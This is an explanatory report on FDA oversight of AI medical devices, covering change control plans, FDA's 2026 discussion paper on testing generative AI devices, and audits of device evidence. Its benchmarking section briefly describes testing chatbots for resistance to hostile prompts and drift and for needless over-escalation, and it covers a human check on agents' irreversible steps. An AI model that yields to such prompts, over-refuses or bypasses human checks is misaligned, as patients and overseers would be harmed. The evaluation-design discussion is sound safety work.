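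The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three-part plan. Like the December 2024 edition, it also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Under federal law (section 515C), FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't bring a weak model to market by promising to improve it. If the device goes through a 510(k), it must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

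FDA reviews a change control plan as part of a device's 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval application. Section 515C mentions only 510(k)s and premarket approval applications, so for De Novo requests FDA relies on its general power to classify new device types. For these devices, it expects to write special controls that may include requirements for the plan. If the maker can't fix problems FDA finds in a plan, FDA may still authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

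Congress also lets competitors use only the original version of a device as a predicate, not a version that the maker has changed under its plan. Otherwise a competitor could claim equivalence to a version that FDA had never examined. The updated version can become a predicate once FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting this part to a few specific changes that the maker can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain on new X-rays from the same machines to raise sensitivity from 90% to at least 93%" might be acceptable. A plan can also cover new sources of the same input, such as another company's scanner, or better performance in a group of patients the device already serves.

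The maker has to state whether people or software will carry out each update, and whether every hospital will get the same one. FDA will consider plans for models that retrain themselves, and suggests that makers limit how far such a model may change. Automatic updating is separate from clinical autonomy, so a radiologist might still check every result from a model that retrains itself each night.

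The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will develop and test each change. It has four components:

1. **Data management:** how the maker will collect new cases, decide which patients have the disease and keep the test cases away from the developers.
2. **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining.
3. **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the statistical tests and the results needed to pass.
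4. **Update procedures:** how the maker will release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterward.

In a hypothetical example from FDA, the maker of a patient monitor wants to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The update passes only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. Without the second condition, the update could pass just by making the monitor less sensitive.

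The maker should compare each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive, five updates could lower the device's sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

If an update fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. FDA allows a retest if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A retest is reasonable if, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the test, but retests also give a poor model more chances to pass by luck. A model with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

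In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For the collapsed-lung program, lowering the cutoff and adding support for a new X-ray machine might each add a tolerable number of false flags, but together they could add so many that radiologists start ignoring the flags.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a change control plan. The device, Fibresolve, is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The article divides the plan into pre-specifications and an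 "algorithm change protocol," the terms used in FDA's 2019 proposal.

The main strength of such a plan is that the maker cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. Its main weakness is that FDA approves the design of the test but does not check the result before the update reaches patients. If the maker later files another submission, FDA wants a summary of the changes but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. If a maker departs from its plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

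### Whether a plan can make software autonomous

Under FDA's current policy, a change control plan cannot turn assistive software into autonomous software, because FDA states that every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Removing the radiologist from the Mark version of the collapsed-lung program would change that use, even if the model stayed the same.

FDA's closest example is software that analyzes skin lesions to help a primary-care provider make a diagnosis. The maker has a plan that lets it extend the software to more smartphones with suitable cameras. It then wants to offer patients a version that would advise them to see a dermatologist if a lesion looks malignant. FDA says this needs a new submission because the plan does not address the many new risks.

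Including the patient version in the maker's original plan might not have been enough, because the limit on intended use also applies to changes listed in a plan. FDA also thinks it would be difficult to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective after most changes to its indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for). It may allow a few such changes, such as use with an additional piece of equipment.

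For a 510(k) device, this limit has a firm basis in section 515C. The changed device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, which requires the same intended use. The part of section 515C that covers devices with premarket approval does not mention equivalence or intended use. FDA could perhaps be more flexible with those devices, but its guidance applies the same limit to both types.

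### UpDoc's plan

The change control plan for UpDoc, an insulin-dosing app that FDA cleared in December 2025, covers several categories of change without changing the app's intended use. FDA's decision summary mentions six categories but lists only five, and the company's summary also gives five.

| Category | Examples from FDA's summary | Limit in the company's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults and definitions | Target glucose range, number of readings to average, highest dose a clinician can set | No change to clinical decision logic |
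| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dosing ranges | Only the insulins and their settings |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales | Must fit within the cleared dosing logic |
| Screens and language | Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts and colors | No change to safety-critical tasks |
| Data entry | Apple HealthKit, new glucose sensors, more voice commands | Same types and quality of data |

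Every update must pass all of UpDoc's automated software tests. Data from a new source must exactly match the values a patient would have entered by hand, with no unit conversion errors. Clinical experts review the changes, and the company runs usability evaluations when the risk warrants them.

The dosing logic must also remain deterministic, so the same inputs and settings always produce the same dose. UpDoc therefore cannot use the plan to let a language model choose doses, since such a model can give different answers to the same question.

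Deterministic logic can still produce a different dose from the same readings after an update. Suppose a patient's last five fasting readings, from oldest to newest, are 95, 100, 100, 105 and 190 mg/dL, and the upper limit of the target range is 130. If the software averages the last three readings, the result is about 132, and the rules may call for more insulin. If an update makes it average all five, the result is 118 and the dose stays the same.

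The dosing features could have the largest effect on treatment. FDA calls them additions, while the company describes an expansion of existing options "within the cleared dosing logic," which sounds narrower. Carbohydrate counting, which adjusts insulin to the content of a meal, would be new to UpDoc. Its predicate, d-Nav, already offers it, which may explain why FDA accepted it as a planned change. It could let the app calculate more of a patient's doses without a clinician approving each one. The clinician would still set the rules, so the app would make more decisions at the same level of autonomy.

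The strength of a 100% pass rate as evidence also depends on what the tests contain. An app that misheard one spoken number in 200 would still have a 61% chance of getting all 100 test entries right. FDA's summary does not include the number of spoken entries UpDoc must test, which would matter especially if the company added Mandarin. None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model behind the conversation, although an outside developer may update that model on its own schedule.

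### A plan for an autonomous retinal device

An autonomous device can also have a change control plan, as long as the changes stay within its existing autonomous use. IDx-DR's special controls have required a protocol for technical changes since 2018, before FDA published its discussion paper on these plans.

The table outlines a plan for an imaginary device similar to IDx-DR that works with one camera model. Its judgments are based on the hypothetical examples in FDA's 2024 guidance, and FDA could decide differently for a real device.

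| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Test, or closest FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more photographs from the same camera | Yes | Compare accuracy with the original on new patients |
| Improve accuracy in an underrepresented group already on the label | Yes | Set a separate pass mark for that group |
| Add a similar camera that meets limits in the plan | Probably | Have clinic staff photograph the same patients with both cameras |
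| Add a camera outside those limits | No | A heat-sensing camera for the skin-lesion software |
| Detect glaucoma as well | No | Collapsed-lung detection added to software that checks feeding tubes |
| Include children | No | Use in patients outside the intended population |
| Predict retinopathy before it appears | No | A monitor that begins to predict instability in advance |
| Let patients test themselves at home | No | The skin-lesion software for patients |

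Adding glaucoma detection would require a new submission even though it would not make the device more autonomous. In FDA's feeding-tube example, the new function is as accurate as the old one and only reorders a radiologist's queue, but it still falls outside the change control plan.

The maker must also follow the protocol for changes that the plan does cover. In an example involving ventilator software, FDA says the maker needs a new submission because it used a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The same would probably apply if a protocol called for three expert graders to set the reference standard but the maker could find only two.

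A change control plan that reuses the original trial's pass mark could let through an update that performs worse than the original device. IDx-DR's original trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and the device's measured sensitivity was 87%. With the same threshold and the same number of diseased patients, an update with a measured sensitivity of 82% would also pass, although it would miss about five more of every 100 people with the disease. A better plan would also limit how far sensitivity could fall below the original's.

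A tight limit requires many patients. With 198 diseased patients, as in the IDx-DR trial, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 87% is almost 5 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,090 diseased patients, or nearly 11,000 people if one in ten has the disease. A maker could test fewer patients by running the old and new versions on the same photographs, since only the cases where they disagree would affect the comparison.

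Stored photographs from ordinary clinics are more useful for retesting this device than stored images are for assistive software, which may need another reader study after an update. FDA asks makers to consider whether testing on a database is enough or whether users need to interact with the device. An autonomous device may therefore be easier to retest, but if testing misses a problem, nobody is there to catch the device's mistakes.

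### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices do not have a change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). According to Innolitics, 12 of 86 authorization records from the second quarter of 2026 (14%) mentioned a plan. FDA had already cleared one of the 12 plans, for HeartFocus, in an earlier submission. HeartFocus guides users as they take heart ultrasound images. Neither of the quarter's two De Novo grants mentioned a plan.

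These figures do not show plans becoming more common, but one quarter is a small sample and the two counts may have used different methods. Devices with plans in the 2026 sample include a fingertip blood pressure monitor, software that sharpens PET scans and a program that estimates the risk that breast cancer will spread.

In the 2024 study, radiology accounted for 15 of the 28 plans, neurology for 4 and anesthesiology for 3. Most AI devices are for radiology, so radiology companies may be no more likely than others to use plans. The counts also cannot be used to compare how large a change each specialty's plans allow or how strict their required tests are.

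The numbers may be low partly because a maker has to foresee its changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't do this when they apply. The European Union is nonetheless considering similar plans for medical devices, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

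Another reason may be that the alternative, a special 510(k), is fairly quick. FDA decided these in a median of 29 days in the second quarter of 2026, and Innolitics found that companies used them for substantial changes. For example, Lunit changed its mammography model and outputs, and Imeka extended its brain-scan software to adolescents, which a plan probably could not have covered. A company that expects one update a year may find a special 510(k) easier than negotiating a plan in advance, while a company that retrains every month has more to gain from a plan.

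### What the public can see

Outsiders often cannot judge whether a plan is strict enough. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the results needed to pass and how users will learn about updates, but makers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. UpDoc's public documents are fairly detailed about the kinds of change, but they do not give the new maximum insulin dose the plan would allow or describe the individual tests behind the 100% pass rate.

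Many summaries also lack basic information about the original device. In the 2024 study, only 77 of the 168 summaries (45.8%) reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients, and only 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. Without knowing how well the first version worked in a particular group, a hospital cannot tell whether an update made the device worse for that group.

FDA reviewers see the full plan. A company could also publish the accuracy of each new version without revealing its development methods, which it has some reason to keep from competitors. FDA already recommends that the labeling of an updated device summarize its current performance and the data behind the change. The recommendation is not binding, but section 515C lets FDA require labeling as part of a plan if users need it to operate the changed device safely and effectively.

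## Proposed competency tests for generative AI devices

The maker of a retinal screening device can test an update on more photographs, because the software takes one kind of input and returns one of two results. A generative AI device, such as a chatbot for patients, is much harder to test because people can ask it anything and it writes a new answer each time. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper about testing such devices roughly the way the medical profession tests doctors.

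### Why generative AI strains ordinary tests

If a chatbot asks a patient about 20 symptoms, each either present or absent, the answers can combine in more than a million ways, before counting the patient's age, medicines and choice of words. Retinal photographs vary too, but IDx-DR uses them to answer only one question, so one trial was enough to estimate its accuracy. A chatbot that discusses chest pain with one patient and a rash with the next would need a separate estimate for each complaint, and no maker can run a trial for every one.

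A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, with one attempt at each. It might always fail the same five, which the maker could then find and fix. Or it might fail any question one time in 20, including one about chest pain. The maker can distinguish these cases only by repeating the questions. If the maker asked every question ten times, a chatbot of the second kind would give at least one wrong answer to about 40% of them.

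Free text is harder to score than a yes-or-no result. A draft X-ray report might describe a fracture correctly but also mention a breathing tube that isn't there, and someone has to decide whether it passes.

A device that scores well on a test may also do worse later. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists parts of a device that can change its answers even when the underlying model stays the same, such as the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it retrieves and the guardrails that block unsafe output.

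### What FDA published

FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. FDA wrote that it does not describe the evidence the agency expects in future submissions or address whether the ideas would need new legal authority. Companies that apply today still use the existing 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes.

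FDA's discussion paper contains 26 questions, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA authorized change control plans as early as 2020, years before it issued guidance on them. Its decisions on individual products may likewise shape how it reviews generative AI devices before it issues guidance.

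### The two-axis risk grid

FDA's grid rates a generative AI function by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
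3. Action under a health professional's supervision, such as prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.
4. The same kinds of action without supervision.

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or how to adjust their background insulin, carries much more. Among automated actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

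Advice to a patient can therefore carry more risk than some actions the software takes by itself. If a chatbot tells a person having a heart attack that the pain is probably indigestion, the person may stay home and die. An unnecessary antibiotic usually does less harm, though it can still cause a serious allergic reaction. FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients are less able than clinicians to recognize a wrong answer. It raises a similar concern about software that gives specialist advice to generalists.

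FDA would look at the substance of the output, not its wording. According to Hall Render, advice can direct action even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should," and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A patient might also begin by asking what a blood thinner does and, ten messages later, ask whether to skip tonight's dose. Because conversations can change in this way, FDA is considering rating a chatbot on how realistic conversations develop, not on its first answer.

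Too much caution also counts as a failure. If a chatbot sent all 1,000 people with a headache to the emergency department, it would catch every brain hemorrhage among them, but nearly everyone would go unnecessarily. Some might then ignore its next warning.

Software that reports a laboratory value or processes a heart signal may be non-directive, meaning it gives no advice, but the user often cannot tell whether the number is right. FDA is therefore considering placing these functions higher on the grid's harm axis.

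The grid is more explicit about autonomy than the legal criteria for device classes, but FDA has not said how the two relate. Covington notes that the paper does not match regions of the grid to Classes I, II and III or to particular amounts of evidence. The paper also does not help a developer determine whether a function is a device.

One weakness of the grid is that it may overstate how much supervision reduces risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. More autonomy raises the probability of harm because fewer people check the output. But in experiments on automation bias, clinicians often accepted wrong output, so software with an inattentive supervisor may be nearly as risky as software with none. FDA would need evidence that the supervisor catches errors before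 treating supervised software as much safer.

### Three products with Breakthrough designation

In 2026, FDA gave Breakthrough designation to three generative AI products that show what kinds of devices are coming. RecovryAI's assistant is for patients recovering from surgery. Cognita CXR and Aidoc's First Read draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists.

Designation is not authorization, and it does not mean that FDA has found the product accurate.

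The two X-ray products are hard to place on the grid. If a draft reads "no collapsed lung" and a radiologist edits and signs it, the draft might count as information that directs the radiologist or as a diagnosis made under supervision. FDA treats assigning a diagnosis as an action, so this classification could affect how much testing the agency expects.

An assistant for surgical patients might need stronger evidence than either of them, even if it only gives information. Suppose a patient asks whether a swollen calf is normal after a knee operation. It often is, but it can also be a sign of a blood clot that could travel to the lungs. If the assistant wrongly reassures the patient, they may never call the surgeon, whereas a radiologist can delete a wrong sentence from a draft.

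### The ten benchmarking elements

FDA's competency-based approach would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through many prepared cases without treating anyone. The maker would test the product as users will receive it, not just the language model inside. FDA does not expect every element of this approach to apply to every device.

The first two columns below follow Innolitics' summary of the ten elements. The third is an inference about what greater autonomy would add, since FDA has not set requirements for each position on the grid.

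| Element | What a test would look for | What more autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a case worsens, and how often it does so needlessly | Reaching someone who can respond |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to hostile prompts, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests | Blocking improper actions as well as answers |
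| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Stopping until a clinician takes over |
| Clinical knowledge | Use of current guidelines, and awareness of drug interactions and special populations | Catching what a prescriber would have caught |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to one diagnosis | Finding facts that no clinician will collect |
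| Calculation | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | Rejecting a bad number before it becomes a dose |
| Communication | Clear language for the user, without coercion or encouragement of overreliance | Confirming that the patient has understood |
| Reliability | The same advice after repetition, rewording or a long conversation | A smaller tolerance for variation |
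| Performance in subgroups | Results by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy | More cases from each group |
| Conduct as an agent | Safe plans, recognition of tool errors, a human check before irreversible steps | Tests of whole sequences of actions |

Benchmarks are especially useful for testing how a device handles rare emergencies. A trial of a surgical-recovery assistant might include only a few patients with a blood clot in the lung, but a manufacturer could write 500 versions of the case, with different ages, symptoms and wording, to test whether the device misses the clot when a patient mentions breathlessness only in passing.

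An overall score could hide a device's failure to recognize emergencies. If 20 of 1,000 test cases are emergencies, a device can miss all 20 and still score 98%. Emergencies therefore need their own pass mark, which the maker should set before testing. Under FDA's approach, makers would specify their methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance.

Benchmark cases also tend to be more complete than real conversations, because the writer knows which facts matter and usually includes them. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, language models did well alone but did not improve people's decisions, so a high benchmark score would have accurately reflected the model's ability but overstated how well the product helped its users.

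FDA names three further problems with public test questions: contamination, when the questions were in a model's training data; saturation, when most models score too high for the test to separate them; and a poor match with real patients. Keeping the questions secret would reduce contamination. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering whether independent organizations could maintain test sets and run part of the assessment. Hospitals could then compare products on the same exam, though makers might prepare for that exam and neglect what it doesn't test.

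### Using AI to grade AI

Grading tens of thousands of free-text answers would take clinicians a long time. FDA's paper leaves open the use of a language model as the expert grader, but the grader, human or not, should be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Innolitics, a consultancy, suggests having people grade about 1,000 answers and using those to set up a model that grades the rest. It sells this kind of work and has promoted the idea since 2024.

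A maker needs to know how the grader does on dangerous answers specifically, because the grader's total can be close to correct even when it misses many of them. Suppose a device gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them dangerous. The grader catches 140 of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 98 of the acceptable ones. Its total of 238 is close to the true number, but it has missed 60 dangerous answers. To measure this, people have to find or write enough dangerous answers to test the grader on.

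A model used to grade another company's model may share its mistakes. Both can learn the same outdated guideline from the same websites, and the grading model would then mark a wrong answer as correct. Clinicians would therefore still have to review a sample of the answers that passed.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

After benchmarking, a maker would test the device under real or realistic conditions. FDA lists five approaches and writes that a prospective study might not always be necessary.

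| Approach | How it works | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data | Accuracy on real, untidy inputs | How people respond to the output |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live clinic, but its output does not affect care | Performance with current patients and equipment | Whether clinicians or patients would use the output well |
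| Standardized patients | Trained actors present the same case repeatedly | Ability to ask questions and follow up | Performance with people who are ill, frightened or vague |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Whether the output meets the standard of care | Whether patients do better |
| Prospective study | The maker enrolls patients and follows them as they use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial | Effects on decisions and possibly on health | Rare harms and later versions |

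Innolitics describes these as steps of increasing rigor, but the best choice also depends on the device. Past records suit First Read, because a chest X-ray from last year is the same input the software would receive today. They suit a chatbot less well, because it may ask something nobody recorded, such as whether the pain spreads to the left arm. An actor playing the patient can answer such questions.

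Shadow deployment also becomes a weaker test as software becomes more autonomous. Suppose an insulin program in shadow mode would have given 10 units, but the clinician gave 14. The patient's next glucose reading reflects the 14 units, so the test doesn't show how the program would respond to the results of its own dose. A small error that would build up over several doses might not appear. For a device that acts repeatedly on the same patient, the maker would need simulations and eventually a supervised prospective study.

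Devices that converse with patients are similarly hard to test, because a device can't hold a conversation with someone who never sees its replies. A maker could have a clinician approve or correct each reply before the patient sees it, but the corrections would change the rest of the conversation, so the results would show only how the device performs under supervision.

The maker also has to choose a standard for the device to meet. FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The median is probably easier to meet, because a panel can correct its individual members' mistakes. The AI in the study of 227 radiologists outperformed most of them, so it would have passed a median-clinician test on the study's X-rays, but that result does not show that it could match a panel.

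A device's autonomy should affect which competency standard it has to meet. A draft-writing program that is slightly worse than the median radiologist might still help by catching what a tired radiologist missed. Without a radiologist to review the drafts, the program's errors would reach the patient, and the case for the higher standard would be much stronger.

FDA concedes that the studies may be too small for traditional tests of effectiveness and asks how makers should set sample sizes. Dangerous advice is hard to test for when it is rare. To be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a maker would need about 3,000 conversations with no instances of it. That is feasible with actors or past records, but expensive in a prospective trial.

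### Devices that plan and act in steps

An agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, often using other software. FDA thinks some health care agents, such as those that coordinate appointments or write documentation, may not be devices. An agent could be a device if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action.

Suppose an agent reads a high potassium result, looks up the patient's medicines, stops one of them and books another blood test. Each step may be easy, but errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time would complete the whole sequence correctly only about 90% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To reach 99% for the sequence, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

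A test that checks only the final result could also miss a dangerous error in how the agent reached it. For example, the agent might read the wrong patient's record but still stop the right medicine because both patients take the same drug. FDA asks how tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the pass marks for an agent.

One benchmarking element calls for a human check before irreversible steps. Giving a clot-dissolving drug is irreversible, for example, whereas stopping a medicine can usually be reversed, at least for a few hours. But a clinician who approves 80 routine requests a day may stop reading them. To test the human check as well as the agent, a maker could plant a few unsafe requests in a simulation and count how many the clinicians reject.

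### Models and updates from outside developers

Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed. The device maker may not know what data went into the model or how it fails. FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for the finished product.

To fill the gap, FDA suggests voluntary master files. The model's developer would give FDA confidential information about the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures, results in different groups and plans for notifying customers of updates. With permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a supplier of gel capsules that tells FDA its recipe but keeps it from the drug companies that buy the capsules.

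A master file could spare several device makers from submitting the same information, but it would not authorize the model for any medical use. FDA recognizes that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Innolitics thinks some might disclose it to attract medical customers. That seems more likely for a small developer that specializes in health than for a large one that earns little from medical devices.

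Model updates are a more immediate problem. A device maker cannot easily write a change control plan for them, because an outside developer may change the model without telling the maker what is different. FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. It is considering controls that range from records in the maker's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

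A maker could write a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any update, then repeat its benchmarks before switching. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The maker could instead run a model on its own computers, so that no outside company can alter it. The maker would then control when the model changes, but would have to find and repair faults that an outside developer might have fixed.

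### The case for assessing AI as medicine assesses doctors

FDA reasons that a device with open-ended inputs needs a process similar to medical training, because its maker cannot test every possible conversation. Medical students, who also cannot be tested on every patient they might meet, pass exams on a sample of problems, work under supervision and gain independence gradually.

Several researchers had already proposed such a system. According to Innolitics, the paper cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) summarizes a related proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, under which licensure would include rigorous training before release.

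Gradual independence is the most useful part of the comparison. A maker could first sell a program that drafts replies for nurses, study which drafts they correct, and later apply to let the program answer some questions directly. Under current policy, that change would need a new submission because it alters the intended use. Evidence from the supervised work would still help if the nurses had read the drafts.

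FDA's paper borrows methods of assessment but does not propose a license for devices. A medical license lets a doctor treat a wide range of conditions, while an FDA authorization covers only the device's intended use. A chatbot that passed tests on recovery from knee surgery would not be authorized to manage heart failure.

The comparison with doctors is weakest in what an exam result implies about untested abilities. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly also read a dose correctly and notice that two records belong to different people, so examiners assume these abilities without testing them. A language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easy one, so its results on a sample of hard questions are weaker evidence of its other abilities than a doctor's would be.

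### Objections and alternatives

The FDA's request drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies took part.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the idea of testing "competency" because the word might suggest that a device has general, humanlike ability. It asked instead for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. In practice the two approaches overlap, since FDA would also choose its tests to fit the device's intended use.

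The proposed tests differ in what a maker may infer about cases it did not test. For software that drafts chest X-ray reports, a maker can list the important findings and test each one. No such list could be complete for a chatbot that answers any question about symptoms, so FDA would have to accept some inference from tested conditions to untested ones. A maker could support that inference by keeping entire diseases out of development and using them only in the final test. If the chatbot did as well on those diseases as on the ones its developers had worked on, there would be more reason to trust it with others.

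The Chamber supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria for placing a device on them, with examples from different fields of medicine. It also opposed treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a drug today. But patients are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, so the FDA could reasonably require the maker of a patient tool to show that its safeguards work without a clinician.

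Another of its concerns was that a small change in how a device is described might greatly change the evidence required. Makers would then design products around the grid's boundaries. Something similar already happens with decision-support software, where disclosing more information can take a product out of FDA review.

Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation resemble the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz sees a bigger gap in the paper's failure to discuss how to write requirements for a device with varied outputs. A maker normally decides first what the product has to achieve, then derives the pass marks from that. But "gives safe advice" is too vague to test, and a testable requirement such as "tells at least 98% of simulated patients with signs of a clot to seek urgent care" covers only one of hundreds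 of dangers.

Clinicians have been more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told FDA developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is reasonable for faults that a doctor could not have detected, but less convincing when the product's safety depends on a doctor reading the output and the doctor didn't read it.

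The American Medical Association wants to limit autonomy itself. Policies it adopted at its 2026 annual meeting describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. A separate resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers." Doctors have a financial interest in limits on autonomy. Applied strictly, they would also rule out IDx-DR, which finds disease in people who often do not see an eye doctor.

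Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion between regulators. For example, passing FDA's tests would not necessarily allow a program to prescribe under state law.

*The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* (Ruttenberg, 2026) objects that FDA's proposal does not mention neurodivergent users. An autistic patient might describe pain very literally, or understate it, and a chatbot trained mostly on other people's descriptions could miss an emergency. The element on subgroups could include such users, but only if makers recruit enough of them for testing.

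A similar split existed before the paper. In early 2025 the device industry group AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). FDA has since prompted another dispute by asking whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. The Coalition for Health AI urged the agency to keep premarket review rigorous and also strengthen surveillance, Targeted News Service reported.

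Makers can also avoid some of the problem by giving the language model less to do. UpDoc leaves insulin doses to fixed rules, which its maker can test like ordinary software. This would not work for a product meant to answer open-ended questions, but many devices do not need that much freedom. A surgical-recovery assistant could use the language model only to recognize symptoms such as a swollen calf or shortness of breath, with a fixed rule that sends every such report to a nurse. The maker would then need to test the model only on how often it recognizes those symptoms.

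## Audits and monitoring of devices already in use

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterward. Doing so makes sense only if monitoring finds the problems that review would have caught. FDA has already authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, and several teams have searched public records to learn what evidence supports them.

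### A search for trials of 1,357 devices

The largest of these searches, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered the AI devices on FDA's list and on a similar list from the American College of Radiology as of December 5, 2025. The team worked in three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name and maker together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission."
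2. Another program collected trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices.
3. The team looked up those registration numbers in PubMed to find published results.

Reviewers then read the registry entries by hand and recorded each trial's size, design and main outcome.

| Stage | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized by December 5, 2025 | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
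| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centered on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centered outcomes included deaths, serious illness, hospital readmissions, quality of life and ability to carry out daily activities. Of the other trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective but list four as retrospective in their breakdown.

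The search could easily miss evidence. A trial that a university runs after a device is cleared will usually not appear in FDA's clearance summary. Makers of radiology software mostly test it on stored images, and researchers seldom register such studies. That may be why only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices.

An older audit suggests that the true number of prospective studies is higher. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that FDA cleared through 2023 and found 53 whose makers reported collecting at least some data prospectively. That is only 8% of the devices, but it is more than the 34 registered trials in the later search, which covered about twice as many devices.

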